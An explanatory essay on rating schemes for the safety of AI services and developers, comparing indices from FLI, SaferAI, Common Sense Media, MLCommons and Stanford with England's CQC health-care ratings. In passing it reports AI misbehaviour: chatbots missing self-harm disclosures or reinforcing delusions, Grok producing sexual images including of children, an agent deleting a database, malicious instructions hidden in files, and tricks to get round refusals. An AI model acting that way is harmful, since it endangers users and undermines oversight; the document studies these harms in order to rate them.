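# Rating Systems for the Safety of AI Services and Their Developers

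## What a safety rating is and which ones exist

A safety rating is a published judgement, on a fixed scale, of how well a service or company meets a fixed set of safety criteria. Crash-test stars for cars and hygiene scores for British restaurants are familiar ratings of this kind. Since 2023, universities, charities and an industry consortium have built ratings for artificial intelligence. These ratings do not all grade the same thing, which causes much of the confusion about them.

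A *developer* is a company that trains an AI model. A *deployer* offers a model to users inside a product, and one company often does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Most users only use a model through an *AI service*, which is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools, settings and support that the deployer adds. Two services built on the same model can respond quite differently to the same question from a fourteen-year-old.

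### The parts of a rating

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026) about twice a year. The index has all the parts of a rating. Its *object*, the thing that receives the grade, is the company, and the July 2026 edition covers nine developers.

*Key questions* are the few broad questions that raters ask about every object, whatever its type. The institute (FLI for short) has six, which it calls "domains". They include current harms, information sharing, and governance, which covers who in a company decides on safety, who can stop a release and who checks. The domains contain 37 *indicators*, which are specific enough for somebody to look up and verify. The questions have to stay the same from one company to the next so that the grades can be compared.

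FLI's staff then gathered public documents, research papers and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. They stopped on 3 June 2026, the *evidence cut-off*, and counted nothing new after that date. The cut-off matters more than it would for restaurant ratings because a developer can release a new model or rewrite a policy in the weeks between cut-off and publication.

A *grade descriptor* is a written description of the evidence that earns a given grade. FLI's seven outside reviewers grade each domain from A to F against what the institute calls absolute performance standards, and they decide how much weight to give each indicator. Other raters allow themselves less discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, attaches a short description to every step of a percentage scale. An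 item scores 25% if the company has partially addressed it with limited information, and 50% if the company has moderately addressed it, with important gaps.

*Aggregation* is the rule that combines several grades into one. FLI averages its reviewers' assessments and converts the average into a letter. It publishes the companies' grades but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Publication is part of the definition because parents and buyers cannot use a scorecard that is kept private.

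The last part is re-rating, because people continue to quote a grade after it is out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave OpenAI a C+. Seven months later OpenAI's grade was a C, though its score had fallen only from 2.31 to 2.28. A C+ begins at 2.3 on the American grade-point scale, so the letters alone make the change look larger than it was.

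### What a rating is not

People discussing AI safety use "rating", "benchmark", "certificate" and "audit" almost interchangeably, and the names organisations give their products add to the confusion.

A benchmark score is the result of running a model through a fixed set of test items. In December 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched what it calls a safety index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company's own test checks whether the refusals withstand common tricks for getting around them. These results are useful, but a developer whose model scores very well could still have nobody with the authority to delay a launch. Raters can use benchmark scores as one kind of evidence. FLI, for example, uses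 them alongside much that no test of a model could measure.

A certificate records that an applicant has met a standard. For example, an accredited certifier can check an organisation's management system against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, and then grant or refuse a certificate. There are no grades above a pass, and the public seldom hears about applicants who failed. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* is a rating despite its title, since it consists of a ranked table of 17 models with letter grades and test scores, marked as preliminary. Ratings can also be mistaken for certificates. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that FLI's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

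In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether one organisation does what a rule or its own policy requires, usually with access to records and staff that outsiders lack. The findings may stay confidential, and they aren't designed to be compared with findings on a competitor. Audits of AI developers are about to become more common in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors' findings would be far better evidence than most raters now have, if the companies disclosed them.

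By contrast, the developer writes a safety case, which Stelling and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. In an inability argument, for example, a developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, set out the tests it ran, and explain why the model's failure on them shows real inability rather than poor testing. Other common arguments are that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A reader judges whether a safety case's argument holds for the one system it covers. Another developer may argue on quite different grounds, which is acceptable in a safety case, but a rating needs a common basis for comparison.

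### A model from health care

The closest working precedent for rating very different services on common terms comes from England. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and adult social care there, has since 2014 rated hospitals, doctors' surgeries and care homes against the same five questions. CQC's *The 5 key questions we ask* gives them in plain language:

- Is the service safe? People have protection from abuse and avoidable harm.
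- Is it effective? Care achieves good outcomes and rests on the best available evidence.
- Is it caring? Staff treat people with compassion, kindness, dignity and respect.
- Is it responsive? The provider organises the service around people's needs.
- Is it well-led? Leadership, management and governance make sure of high-quality care, encourage learning and promote an open and fair culture.

The grades are outstanding, good, requires improvement and inadequate. CQC lists "quality statements" under each question, which are commitments that providers should meet, and links them to the regulations that providers must follow.

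CQC asks the same questions of different kinds of service but looks at different evidence for each. An inspector asking whether a care home is safe might look at falls and at how staff handle medicines, while in a GP surgery the same question might lead to repeat prescriptions and missed test results. This approach is relevant to AI because AI services vary at least as widely, from a homework helper to an agent that writes and runs code on a company's servers. CQC's fifth question is about leadership, which it grades separately, so a home whose residents are doing well can still get a poor grade for chaotic management. Ratings based only on product tests don't cover how well a developer is managed.

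### The main ratings of AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes an index that grades companies. In the Summer 2026 edition, which was still on FLI's home page in early December, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest domain was existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI systems far more capable than today's. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its way of developing models, which it releases for anyone to download and modify. NDTV's version of the AFP story, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but FLI's own table has them the other way round, so it is safer to take ranks from that table.

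SaferAI grades something narrower, a developer's *safety framework*, which is its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on each criterion would score 51% according to the study's summary, or 54% according to its results section. Because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, the gap between that combined score and the median is more informative than the low scores themselves.

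These scores have several limitations, most of which the study discloses. The scorers took each document at face value, so a company with good safety practices but little documentation scores too low, and one that breaks its written commitments scores too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which then came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

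Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that many parents know for its age ratings of films, grades products that young people use. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the organisation's testers pose as various kinds of teenagers, where possible on accounts set up for minors with the protections switched on, and then rate the product's risk on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable. They assess current harm to children, not possible future dangers. The organisation publishes its assessments product by product rather than as a yearly ranking. In one of its better-known results, from September 2025, it rated both the under-13 and the teen versions of Google's Gemini chatbot high risk. Its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, though it states that it keeps full editorial control.

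AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an engineering consortium whose members include large AI companies. Testers send a system thousands of prompts across twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and the share of unacceptable answers determines a grade from poor to excellent. AILuminate is between a benchmark and a rating because it has grades and published rules for awarding them, but uses only one kind of evidence. In the first general results, from December 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o earned "good". Developers have long since replaced those models, and the grades do not apply to the newer ones.

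Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average across thirteen companies was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the indicators between editions. A company with a poor safety record can still score high, because a full and honest account of careless work would earn points.

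| Scheme | Object | Scale | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Companies | A+ to F | Summer 2026 (July 2026) |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | Published safety frameworks | 0 to 100% | 2025 study of twelve frameworks |
| Common Sense Media, risk assessments | Products used by children and teenagers | Minimal, low, moderate, high, unacceptable risk | Continuous, one product at a time |
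| MLCommons, AILuminate | Responses of models to hazardous prompts | Poor, fair, good, very good, excellent | Version 1.0 (December 2024) |
| Stanford, Foundation Model Transparency Index | Developers' disclosure | 0 to 100 points | December 2025 |

Several of these schemes rate Google. FLI gives its AI laboratory a C for the company's conduct, SaferAI gives the laboratory 20% for its framework, and Common Sense Media rates Google's chatbot for teenagers "high risk". These results don't contradict each other, and a reader could infer little about any one of them from the other two.

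### Who uses ratings, and for what

Parents have perhaps the simplest decision, which is whether a child may use a particular product and with which settings. A company-level grade hardly helps them. They need a recent rating of the product as the child will use it. Teachers and school administrators face much the same decision, but for hundreds of children at once.

A business buying an AI service has to pick a vendor and decide what to demand in the contract. eWeek suggests that FLI's grades are more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for ranking products, which seems right. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a developer's model is a deployer as well as a buyer, and Stelling and colleagues point out that such deployers may inherit operational and liability risks from the developer. Investors worry about whether a lawsuit, a ban or a serious accident could reduce the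 value of what they own.

Regulators use ratings to decide what to investigate and what to require. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Officials who must distinguish adequate frameworks from empty ones can start with scores on individual criteria. An overall letter grade is of little use to them because no law requires a company to earn a particular grade.

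Developers have to decide what to fix first, so the detail under their grades is more useful to them than the grades themselves. Stelling and colleagues wrote a specific suggestion for each of their 780 pairings of company and criterion. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives each company a short list of changes that it thinks would take relatively modest effort. Its first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. FLI openly relies on reputational pressure, and a single letter that fits in a headline serves that purpose well. The letter is less useful to a buyer or a parent, and a rater who wants to help them too will have to publish more detail.

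## Choosing what to rate and writing the questions

A rater has to decide what to grade before writing any questions, because a good question about a company may make no sense for a chatbot. In AI, the main candidates are the model, the service, one customer's deployment of that service, and the developer.

The model is the easiest to test, because a rater can send several models the same prompts and compare the answers within a day. But hardly anyone uses a model on its own, and the same answer can be safe in one service and unsafe in another. Suppose someone gives their weight and asks how many paracetamol tablets would be dangerous. A nurse using a hospital's assistant needs the correct figure straight away. If a fifteen-year-old asks a companion chatbot the same question at midnight, the service should treat it as a possible sign of crisis rather than simply give the number.

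Rating the service deals with this problem because raters then test the model together with its instructions, filters and settings. Common Sense Media takes this approach, and its researchers map every feature of a product before testing it. They also assess AI features inside other products, such as a search engine's AI-generated answers, in the form children encounter them.

Even so, customers can use the same service in different ways. A software company may let a coding agent only suggest changes, while another company gives the same agent the passwords to its live servers. Rating each deployment separately would capture the difference, but there are too many deployments for any rater to cover, and few people besides the customer would read the result. It makes more sense for a rater to publish the conditions under which a service earned its grade and let customers check whether their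 own deployments meet them.

Some risks don't show up in products, because developers use new models internally before they sell them. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external testing related to this internal use. OpenAI said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff. No rating of ChatGPT would have shown this, so a scheme meant to cover such risks has to rate the developer as well.

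The choice of what to rate can also change the ranking. In 2024 SaferAI scored everything that developers had published, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. Its 2025 study covered only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that they narrowed the study because a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped, and because large companies had an advantage from publishing more. In the 2025 study, Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while FLI, which grades whole companies, puts DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, while DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A one-point lead means little by itself, but the contrast with FLI's ranking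 is large enough to show how much the results depend on what is rated.

A rating scheme for parents and buyers should probably focus on the service and grade its developer separately.

### Who controls what

At least four parties can affect how safe a service is, and a rater who confuses them will send questions to people who can't answer them.

| Party | What it controls | A failure it could prevent |
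|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, the model's default behaviour, testing before release, when old versions retire | The model goes along with a user's delusions |
| Hosting company | The servers that run the model, their security, stored conversations and logs | Outsiders read private conversations |
| Deployer | Instructions, filters, tools, age checks, default settings, complaints | Teenagers' accounts open with adult settings |
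| Customer | Who may use the service, which systems it can reach, whether a person approves its actions | An agent deletes a database that it never needed to touch |

A company that runs its own chatbot in its own data centres is developer, host and deployer at once. When a developer releases a model for download, anyone who deploys it can retrain it and may remove its safeguards. One of FLI's indicators covers how well developers protect against this. An update from the developer can also change a service suddenly, even if the deployer does nothing. A published rating therefore has to name the model version, account type and settings that the raters used.

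Developers and deployers often share responsibility for a failure. If a companion chatbot misses a teenager's clear mention of self-harm, the deployer could add a filter and the developer could retrain the model. Raters should grade the service either way, since the teenager was using one product, but they should state in the written report who can fix the fault.

### What the existing schemes ask

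CQC's five key questions are too broad for an inspector to answer directly. The framework CQC introduced in 2023 divides them into 34 quality statements: eight under safe, six under effective, five under caring, seven under responsive and eight under well-led. Their topics include infection control, medicines, staff's freedom to speak up and environmental sustainability.

Professor Sir Mike Richards examined these statements in CQC (2024), a review that the regulator commissioned and published. He found the topics broadly similar to those of earlier hospital inspections but thought some were in the wrong place. Staff wellbeing, for instance, comes under "caring" when it might fit better under "well-led". Other statements combine topics he would separate, such as an organisation's culture and its strategy. Someone rating AI companies could easily make the same mistake with an indicator like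 "has a safety team and publishes its test results", since a company might do one but not the other.

His more serious objection was that the framework's emphasis on people's experience of care appeared to play down outcomes. Patients initially reported good experiences with Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon who carried out needless operations, and Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered patients. Rating a companion chatbot by asking teenagers whether they like it could miss harm in the same way.

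Common Sense Media uses eight principles: AI should keep children and teenagers safe, be effective, prioritise fairness, put people first, support human connection, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable. Under each principle, its researchers ask a series of questions, such as whether a product creates dependence or makes clear that its friendliness is simulated.

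On top of the principles come the "Red Lines", categories of harm where one failure can do extreme and often irreversible damage. There are currently five:

- helping with suicide or self-harm
- helping with the sexual exploitation of minors, including grooming and synthetic images
- helping someone get or use dangerous substances
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect a loss of touch with reality
- helping with disordered eating

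The organisation chooses which of these to test based on what the product does. It also sets demanding thresholds, currently requiring a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures.

This set covers what a young person would go through well, but it covers the company much less thoroughly. Researchers ask what responsible AI practices the makers have committed to and whether anyone has been held accountable for past failures, but not who could stop a launch. Some questions are also too open to serve as indicators. For example, two competent people could give very different answers to "What bad things could happen through bad luck?"

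Of FLI's 37 indicators, ten fall under information sharing, nine under current harms, six under risk assessment, and four each under safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. The July 2026 edition added two indicators, one on serious incidents and how the company responded to them, and one on military use. FLI acknowledges that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate real harm because they capture little of, for example, the effect on users' independent thinking or on schools. It leaves out the protection of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft because companies rarely disclose what they do. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

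Another weakness is that half of the information-sharing indicators concern voluntary cooperation. They include signing the EU's code of practice, returning FLI's own survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer could test its models carefully and still decline to endorse that statement. These indicators are easy to check, but they partly measure whether a company agrees with the people rating it.

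SaferAI's questions are the most detailed. Stelling and colleagues divide their 65 criteria among four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has its own checklist. For one criterion, raters check whether the company's framework states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as economic damage from cyberattacks and number of deaths from biological weapons.

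That precision limits the study's scope. It takes commitments at face value and doesn't check whether the processes that companies describe are any good. A developer could earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high for any model to reach in time. FLI borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-frameworks domain, so the two schemes share any gaps in those questions, although FLI's reviewers do their own scoring.

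| Scheme | Broad questions | Detail beneath them | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQC (2023 framework) | 5 key questions | 34 quality statements | Little emphasis on outcomes; nothing on use of resources |
| Common Sense Media | 8 principles, plus 5 Red Lines | Open questions and a test plan for each product | Most company governance; possible future harms; adult users |
| FLI | 6 domains | 37 indicators | Individual products; security of model weights; safety culture |
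| SaferAI | 4 dimensions | 65 weighted criteria | Actual practice; quality of the processes |

SaferAI asks whether a company looks for dangers that aren't already on the list, and every scheme should include this kind of question. A fixed set of questions covers only the harms people had thought of when they wrote it, and new AI products often cause others. All twelve developers scored between 0 and 10% on this question.

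### A fixed core with specific indicators beneath it

None of the three AI schemes could usefully rate a teenagers' chatbot, a coding agent and a hospital assistant. Common Sense Media's questions are about children, and FLI and SaferAI would give all three services the same result if one developer had made the underlying model.

One solution, used by CQC, is to ask the same few broad questions about every service and vary the indicators beneath them by type of service. In the draft frameworks CQC published in 2026, each of the five key questions has three to seven "key lines of enquiry", which set out what inspectors will look at. Four sectors have separate frameworks, each describing what the four grades look like in that sector. The frameworks also contain "I statements", which describe good care from the point of view of somebody receiving it.

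CQC puts detailed guidance on particular types of service in documents separate from its frameworks. It will consult before making significant changes to the frameworks, but it can update the guidance quickly. AI raters need this separation even more than CQC does. A question like "does it avoid serious harm?" should last for many years, but a test of whether an agent resists the latest form of attack may be obsolete by the next edition.

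To see how the design works, imagine three services that different companies have built on the same model:

- A companion chatbot for people aged 13 to 17 has a personality, remembers past conversations and sends notifications.
- A coding agent writes software for business customers and can run commands on their live systems.
- A hospital triage assistant asks patients in an emergency department about their symptoms and suggests to a nurse how urgently each one needs a doctor.

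The five questions below adapt CQC's for AI. They are an illustration, and no existing scheme uses them. "Provider" here means the deployer.

| Question | Companion chatbot | Coding agent | Triage assistant | Same for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it avoid serious harm? | Recognises signs of self-harm, eating disorders and grooming, and points to human help | Asks before deleting data; ignores malicious instructions hidden in files | Does not give low priority to a probable stroke or heart attack | The provider tests for the worst plausible harms and looks for new ones |
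| Does it work as claimed? | Stays suitable for the user's age in long conversations | Its code works and opens no security holes | Its priorities match those of experienced nurses, for every group of patients | The provider makes claims that others can test, and states known limits |
| Does it serve users' interests? | Encourages friendships and sleep over longer sessions | Reports its own failures honestly; stays within the task | Lets patients ask for a person at any point | Users know that they are dealing with AI; the provider collects only the data it needs |
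| Does the provider respond to problems? | A parent or teenager can report a conversation and reach a person | Customers can trace and undo what the agent did | Nurses can report a wrong priority through the hospital's incident system | The provider acts on serious reports within a stated time and tells those affected |
| Is the provider well governed? | Someone with child-safety expertise approves changes | Security staff approve new permissions | A senior clinician approves changes | A named person can suspend the service; the provider checks each new model version before switching to it |

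The indicators under the first question have almost nothing in common across the three services. For example, testing whether the triage assistant deletes databases would be uninformative. Under the fifth question, only the necessary expertise differs, so a rater could write most of the governance indicators once and use them for every service. The second and third questions fall between these extremes. Honesty about failure matters in all three services, but it is vital in an agent whose user may never read the code.

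The fourth question is narrower than CQC's original, in which "responsive" covers how well a service fits people's needs and whether everyone has fair access to it. Here it covers complaints and incidents, and people's needs come under the third question. This suits AI services because a provider can change them for all users within hours of learning about a fault, but some providers take months.

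A rater also has to decide how to account for the developer. The developer's decisions about training and release affect all three services, and none of the three deployers can change them. The simplest approach is to grade the developer's governance once and publish that grade beside each service's own. If the rater included it in the fifth question, a well-run deployer would lose marks for something outside its control, and a badly run one could benefit from its supplier's good reputation.

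Deciding which indicators apply is hard because AI services don't stay in one category. A homework helper can become a companion when a lonely pupil starts confiding in it. Common Sense Media handles part of this problem with a category for "multiuse" products such as general chatbots, which go through additional testing in five areas, including robustness and truthfulness. A more general rule would choose indicators based on who uses the service, what it can act on, and which decisions depend on it. Raters would then apply the companion indicators to any service that teenagers use for long personal conversations, however it is marketed.

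### CQC's experience with a single framework

CQC has changed its approach to specialisation more than once. Dash (2024), in *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, recounts that when the regulator began work in 2009, it used generalist inspectors who checked whether services complied with standards. In 2013, after many critical reports, it switched to larger, more expert teams and to ratings on five domains. By the early 2020s it had four separate assessment frameworks for different sectors and decided to merge them.

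CQC gave three reasons when it announced the single framework in July 2022. It wanted to make things simpler so that it could focus on what matters to people. It wanted to better reflect how different types of service, and services across a local area, deliver care. And it wanted one framework to connect registration (the approval a provider needs before opening) with later assessments of quality. CQC's staff told Richards they understood the aim to be consistency in approach and judgements.

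The case for merging the frameworks was reasonable. An elderly patient may go from a care home to a hospital and back within two weeks, and problems in the handover are easier to see if inspectors at both places use the same terms. Merging would also remove duplication. The case is arguably stronger for AI, because one chatbot can easily switch between tutoring, companionship and programming.

CQC's *Our new assessment approach update December 2023* (2023) records that the framework came into use on 21 November 2023, initially with a small number of providers. It then spread region by region. Within a year, two reviews had found that it wasn't working.

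Penelope Dash led the independent review, which heard from more than 300 people. Her seven concerns about the framework included vague language, too little information about what care looks like at each rating, insufficient attention to whether care is effective, and no reference to the efficient use of resources. She also criticised a 2023 reorganisation that moved inspectors from three specialist directorates into mixed local teams, after which providers lost confidence in inspectors who didn't know their sector.

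Dash reports that inspections and assessments fell from almost 15,800 in 2019 to 6,700 in 2023. The single framework can't have caused much of that fall, since CQC used it for only the last few weeks of 2023. The pandemic, the reorganisation and the troubled introduction of new IT systems all came between those two years.

Richards's review gives better evidence about the framework itself, because he spoke to staff who had used it. By September 2024 they had carried out 1,379 inspections with it, 885 of them in adult social care. According to CQC, they reported almost unanimously that the framework did not take account of the major differences in size, complexity and function between services. They still found the five key questions helpful and considered the 34 quality statements broadly acceptable.

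Most of their complaints were about the system CQC had built around the questions. Inspectors had to consider up to six categories of evidence for each quality statement, such as observation, processes and outcomes, and the design gave every category equal weight. That makes little sense, because a hospital's effectiveness shows mainly in its outcomes, while a carer's kindness shows mainly in what people say and what inspectors see. Uploading all this evidence could delay a report by several months, and one correspondent told Richards that "it takes longer to look at less". There was virtually no support for scoring each category, and in some cases the scores produced a "good" rating for a service that was breaking regulations.

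The single framework was also applied differently across services. Inspectors of adult social care initially looked at five of the 34 statements and later at ten to twelve. Experts were recommending 18 for primary care and 21 for emergency departments, while dental inspections used seven. Selecting the relevant statements is sensible in principle, but staff found the reasons for the selection unclear. When inspectors covered only part of a key question, they had to rely on older findings to rate it, some several years out of date. An AI scheme can avoid these problems by setting a minimum group of indicators under every question for each type of service and publishing the reasons for the choice.

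Richards's review cites a comparison in which CQC found major differences between the ratings of around 150 GP practices it had assessed under the old method and those of around 150 it had assessed under the new one. Because these were two separate groups, some of the difference may have come from the practices rather than the method.

The framework did badly by its own aims. Richards concluded that it was no simpler than what it had replaced and did not accurately reflect the quality of care. Registration managers saw no evidence that it had connected their work to later assessments. But CQC had changed its framework, software and teams at nearly the same time, and staff felt there had not been enough testing or training. It is therefore hard to say how a single framework would have performed with specialist inspectors and working software. The complaints are a much stronger argument against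 uniform evidence rules than against common questions.

CQC has since drawn much the same conclusion. Its consultation on new proposals in late 2025 received 1,703 responses, and *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026) reports that about 95% of respondents supported each of the changes to the framework. CQC is keeping the five key questions but returning to separate frameworks for adult social care, mental health care, hospitals, and primary care and community services. It is dropping the quality statements and the scores, and inspectors will judge each key question as a whole. Four Chief Inspectors now lead teams that specialise by sector, according to CQC's *Our January update*. The sector boundaries remain uncertain because CQC is considering whether to split primary care from community services.

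CQC still assesses local authorities, which arrange social care for their residents, under a separate approach. CQC's *Our updated approach to assessing local authorities* keeps nine quality statements in four themes and adds descriptions of what each level of performance looks like. Commissioning care is different from providing it in a home, and CQC had never tried to rate both authorities and homes on all 34 quality statements.

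The regulator is testing more carefully this time. CQC's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026) describes pilots from June to October 2026, with a final evaluation in November. Providers who volunteer receive a pilot report alongside their standard one, and the pilot judgement has no legal force. Because both methods cover the same providers, the results should allow a much fairer comparison than the two groups of GP practices did, though volunteers may not be typical. A rater of AI services who plans to replace a set of questions could also run the old and new sets on the same services for one edition.

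Progress has been slower than CQC intended. In November 2025, CQC expected to publish final frameworks in summer 2026 and start using them at the end of that year. By late August 2026, it was still piloting drafts and planning further discussions with each sector for the autumn, according to its *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*.

In a survey reported in the NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* (2026), only 27% of NHS trust leaders agreed that CQC's current approach reflected the needs of their sector, and 41% disagreed. NHS trusts run public hospitals and other health services. People who face inspection have their own reasons to criticise it, and because the new frameworks are still in draft, the leaders were mainly judging the approach that CQC is trying to replace.

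## Gathering evidence and checking it

Most evidence about AI companies comes from the companies themselves, because it costs almost nothing to collect and outsiders have little else. It helps to sort evidence by how easily the rated company could shape it. A company writes its own policies and survey answers. It has less influence over tests run by outsiders, less still over court records and former employees, and least over an inspector with access to its files. The cost of collecting evidence rises in roughly the same order, so most raters rely on the cheaper kinds, which companies can shape more easily.

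Suppose the provider of a companion chatbot for teenagers claims that a named person can suspend the service at any time. A rater can confirm within minutes that the provider makes this claim, but checking whether it is true is much harder.

### What companies write and say

A policy can show who has the power to suspend the service, what would trigger a suspension, and whether the chief executive may overrule it. Model documentation, such as the "system card" that many developers publish with a new model, describes the tests they ran and the results they chose to report. Anyone can look up these documents and check the rater's reading of them, but the documents can't show whether staff follow them.

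SaferAI's raters deliberately read only safety frameworks, because these are formal commitments and because large companies publish more of everything else. Stelling and colleagues add that model documentation varies in depth even between models from the same company, which makes consistent scoring difficult. It is also hard to give companies credit for practices described in older papers. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for unforeseen dangers in 2022, but the scorers couldn't tell whether the company still did this.

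Ratings based on companies' public statements score quiet companies too low and companies that break their promises too high. For example, xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company broke it by releasing its Grok 4 model without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack tests, and the final version, published the following month, no longer contained them. A rater who read only the final version would not learn that the limits had existed or that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

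Stelling and colleagues defend their harsh scoring of companies that disclose little by saying that they chose criteria companies ought to document publicly. This defense is fair if the score describes the framework, but weaker if readers take the score as a measure of how safely the company operates, as many will.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplements its desk research with a survey, which can gather information that isn't in any public document. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, it sent 35 questions to nine companies on 20 April. Nearly half concerned whistleblowing. Others covered outside testing before release, including any financial ties between the company and its testers. Most questions were multiple choice, and companies could skip any they found difficult or inconvenient. FLI published the answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while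 Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had failed to reply since the index began.

The survey produced new information. Meta, for instance, keeps its full whistleblowing policy private but answered questions about what it covers. However, a company answering a multiple-choice question can see which answer looks best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the strongest of three descriptions of their whistleblowing teams' independence, under which the team can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Since these answers were identical, reviewers distinguished the companies by their conduct, and marked Meta down partly because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

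FLI acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Asking for specific facts would reduce this problem a little. For example, a rater could ask when someone last suspended the service and for how long, rather than whether someone can suspend it, which is easy to answer with a yes. The company would then have to give a date that a journalist or former employee could contradict.

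### Tests that outsiders run

Benchmark results are harder for a developer to shape because someone else wrote the test and every company faces the same items. A developer can still prepare for a public benchmark, or train on its questions by accident. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the thirteen companies it scored adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests whose results they reported. Without that information, a rater can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions.

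Common Sense Media uses benchmarks to supplement its own tests, but warns that a company can improve its score without removing the underlying harm. FLI draws on four groups of safety benchmarks, and one of its reviewers compared passing them to meeting "basic functionality".

Hands-on testing gets closer to what users experience. Common Sense Media first sends the company a formal request for information, and it completes the assessment whether or not the company responds. Its researchers then write a test plan for each product, drawing on expert advice and examples of real conversations between children. They test with teenage personas that range from curious to vulnerable to provocative, using both single questions and longer exchanges. Because the company doesn't write the prompts, a product that looks good only in the company's own demonstrations is unlikely to do well.

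Researchers often repeat a prompt or try variants of it, because the same chatbot can answer a question well once and badly the next time. If a chatbot misses one in ten clear disclosures of self-harm, a tester who tries once will probably see a good answer. Even after twenty independent tries, the chance of seeing no failure is about 12% (0.9^20). To be 95% confident that a product meets Common Sense Media's 95% threshold for crisis disclosures, a tester would need 59 tries in a row without a miss, and more if any try failed. Few people could do that by hand for every type of crisis, so a serious test of rare failures needs some automation.

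Persona testing has other limits. Adults imitating teenagers can't easily reproduce a relationship that a lonely fifteen-year-old has built over six months. Testers can document a failure without learning why it happened or whether the company already knew about it. The results describe the product as it was on the days of testing, and the company may change it without telling anyone. Before publishing, the organisation shows its findings to the company, which can correct factual mistakes but can't edit the report.

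### Records, staff and inspectors

Incident reports and court records cover harm to real users, including harm that nobody thought to test for. They lowered several grades in FLI's 2026 index. xAI failed the current-harms domain after reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexual images, including images of children.

Raters have to separate allegations from findings. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. By contrast, a jury found against Meta for $375 million in a case over children's safety. Jurors hear both sides and see evidence that outsiders usually can't get, but their verdict may come years after the events and concern a version of the product that no longer exists. Popular products also attract more lawsuits than obscure ones, and a clean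 record may only mean that nobody has investigated the product.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, using only what the companies had published and excluding leaks and press reports. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. That control is a serious drawback for a safety rating. FLI treats journalists' investigations as important evidence because they have exposed practices that companies hadn't disclosed.

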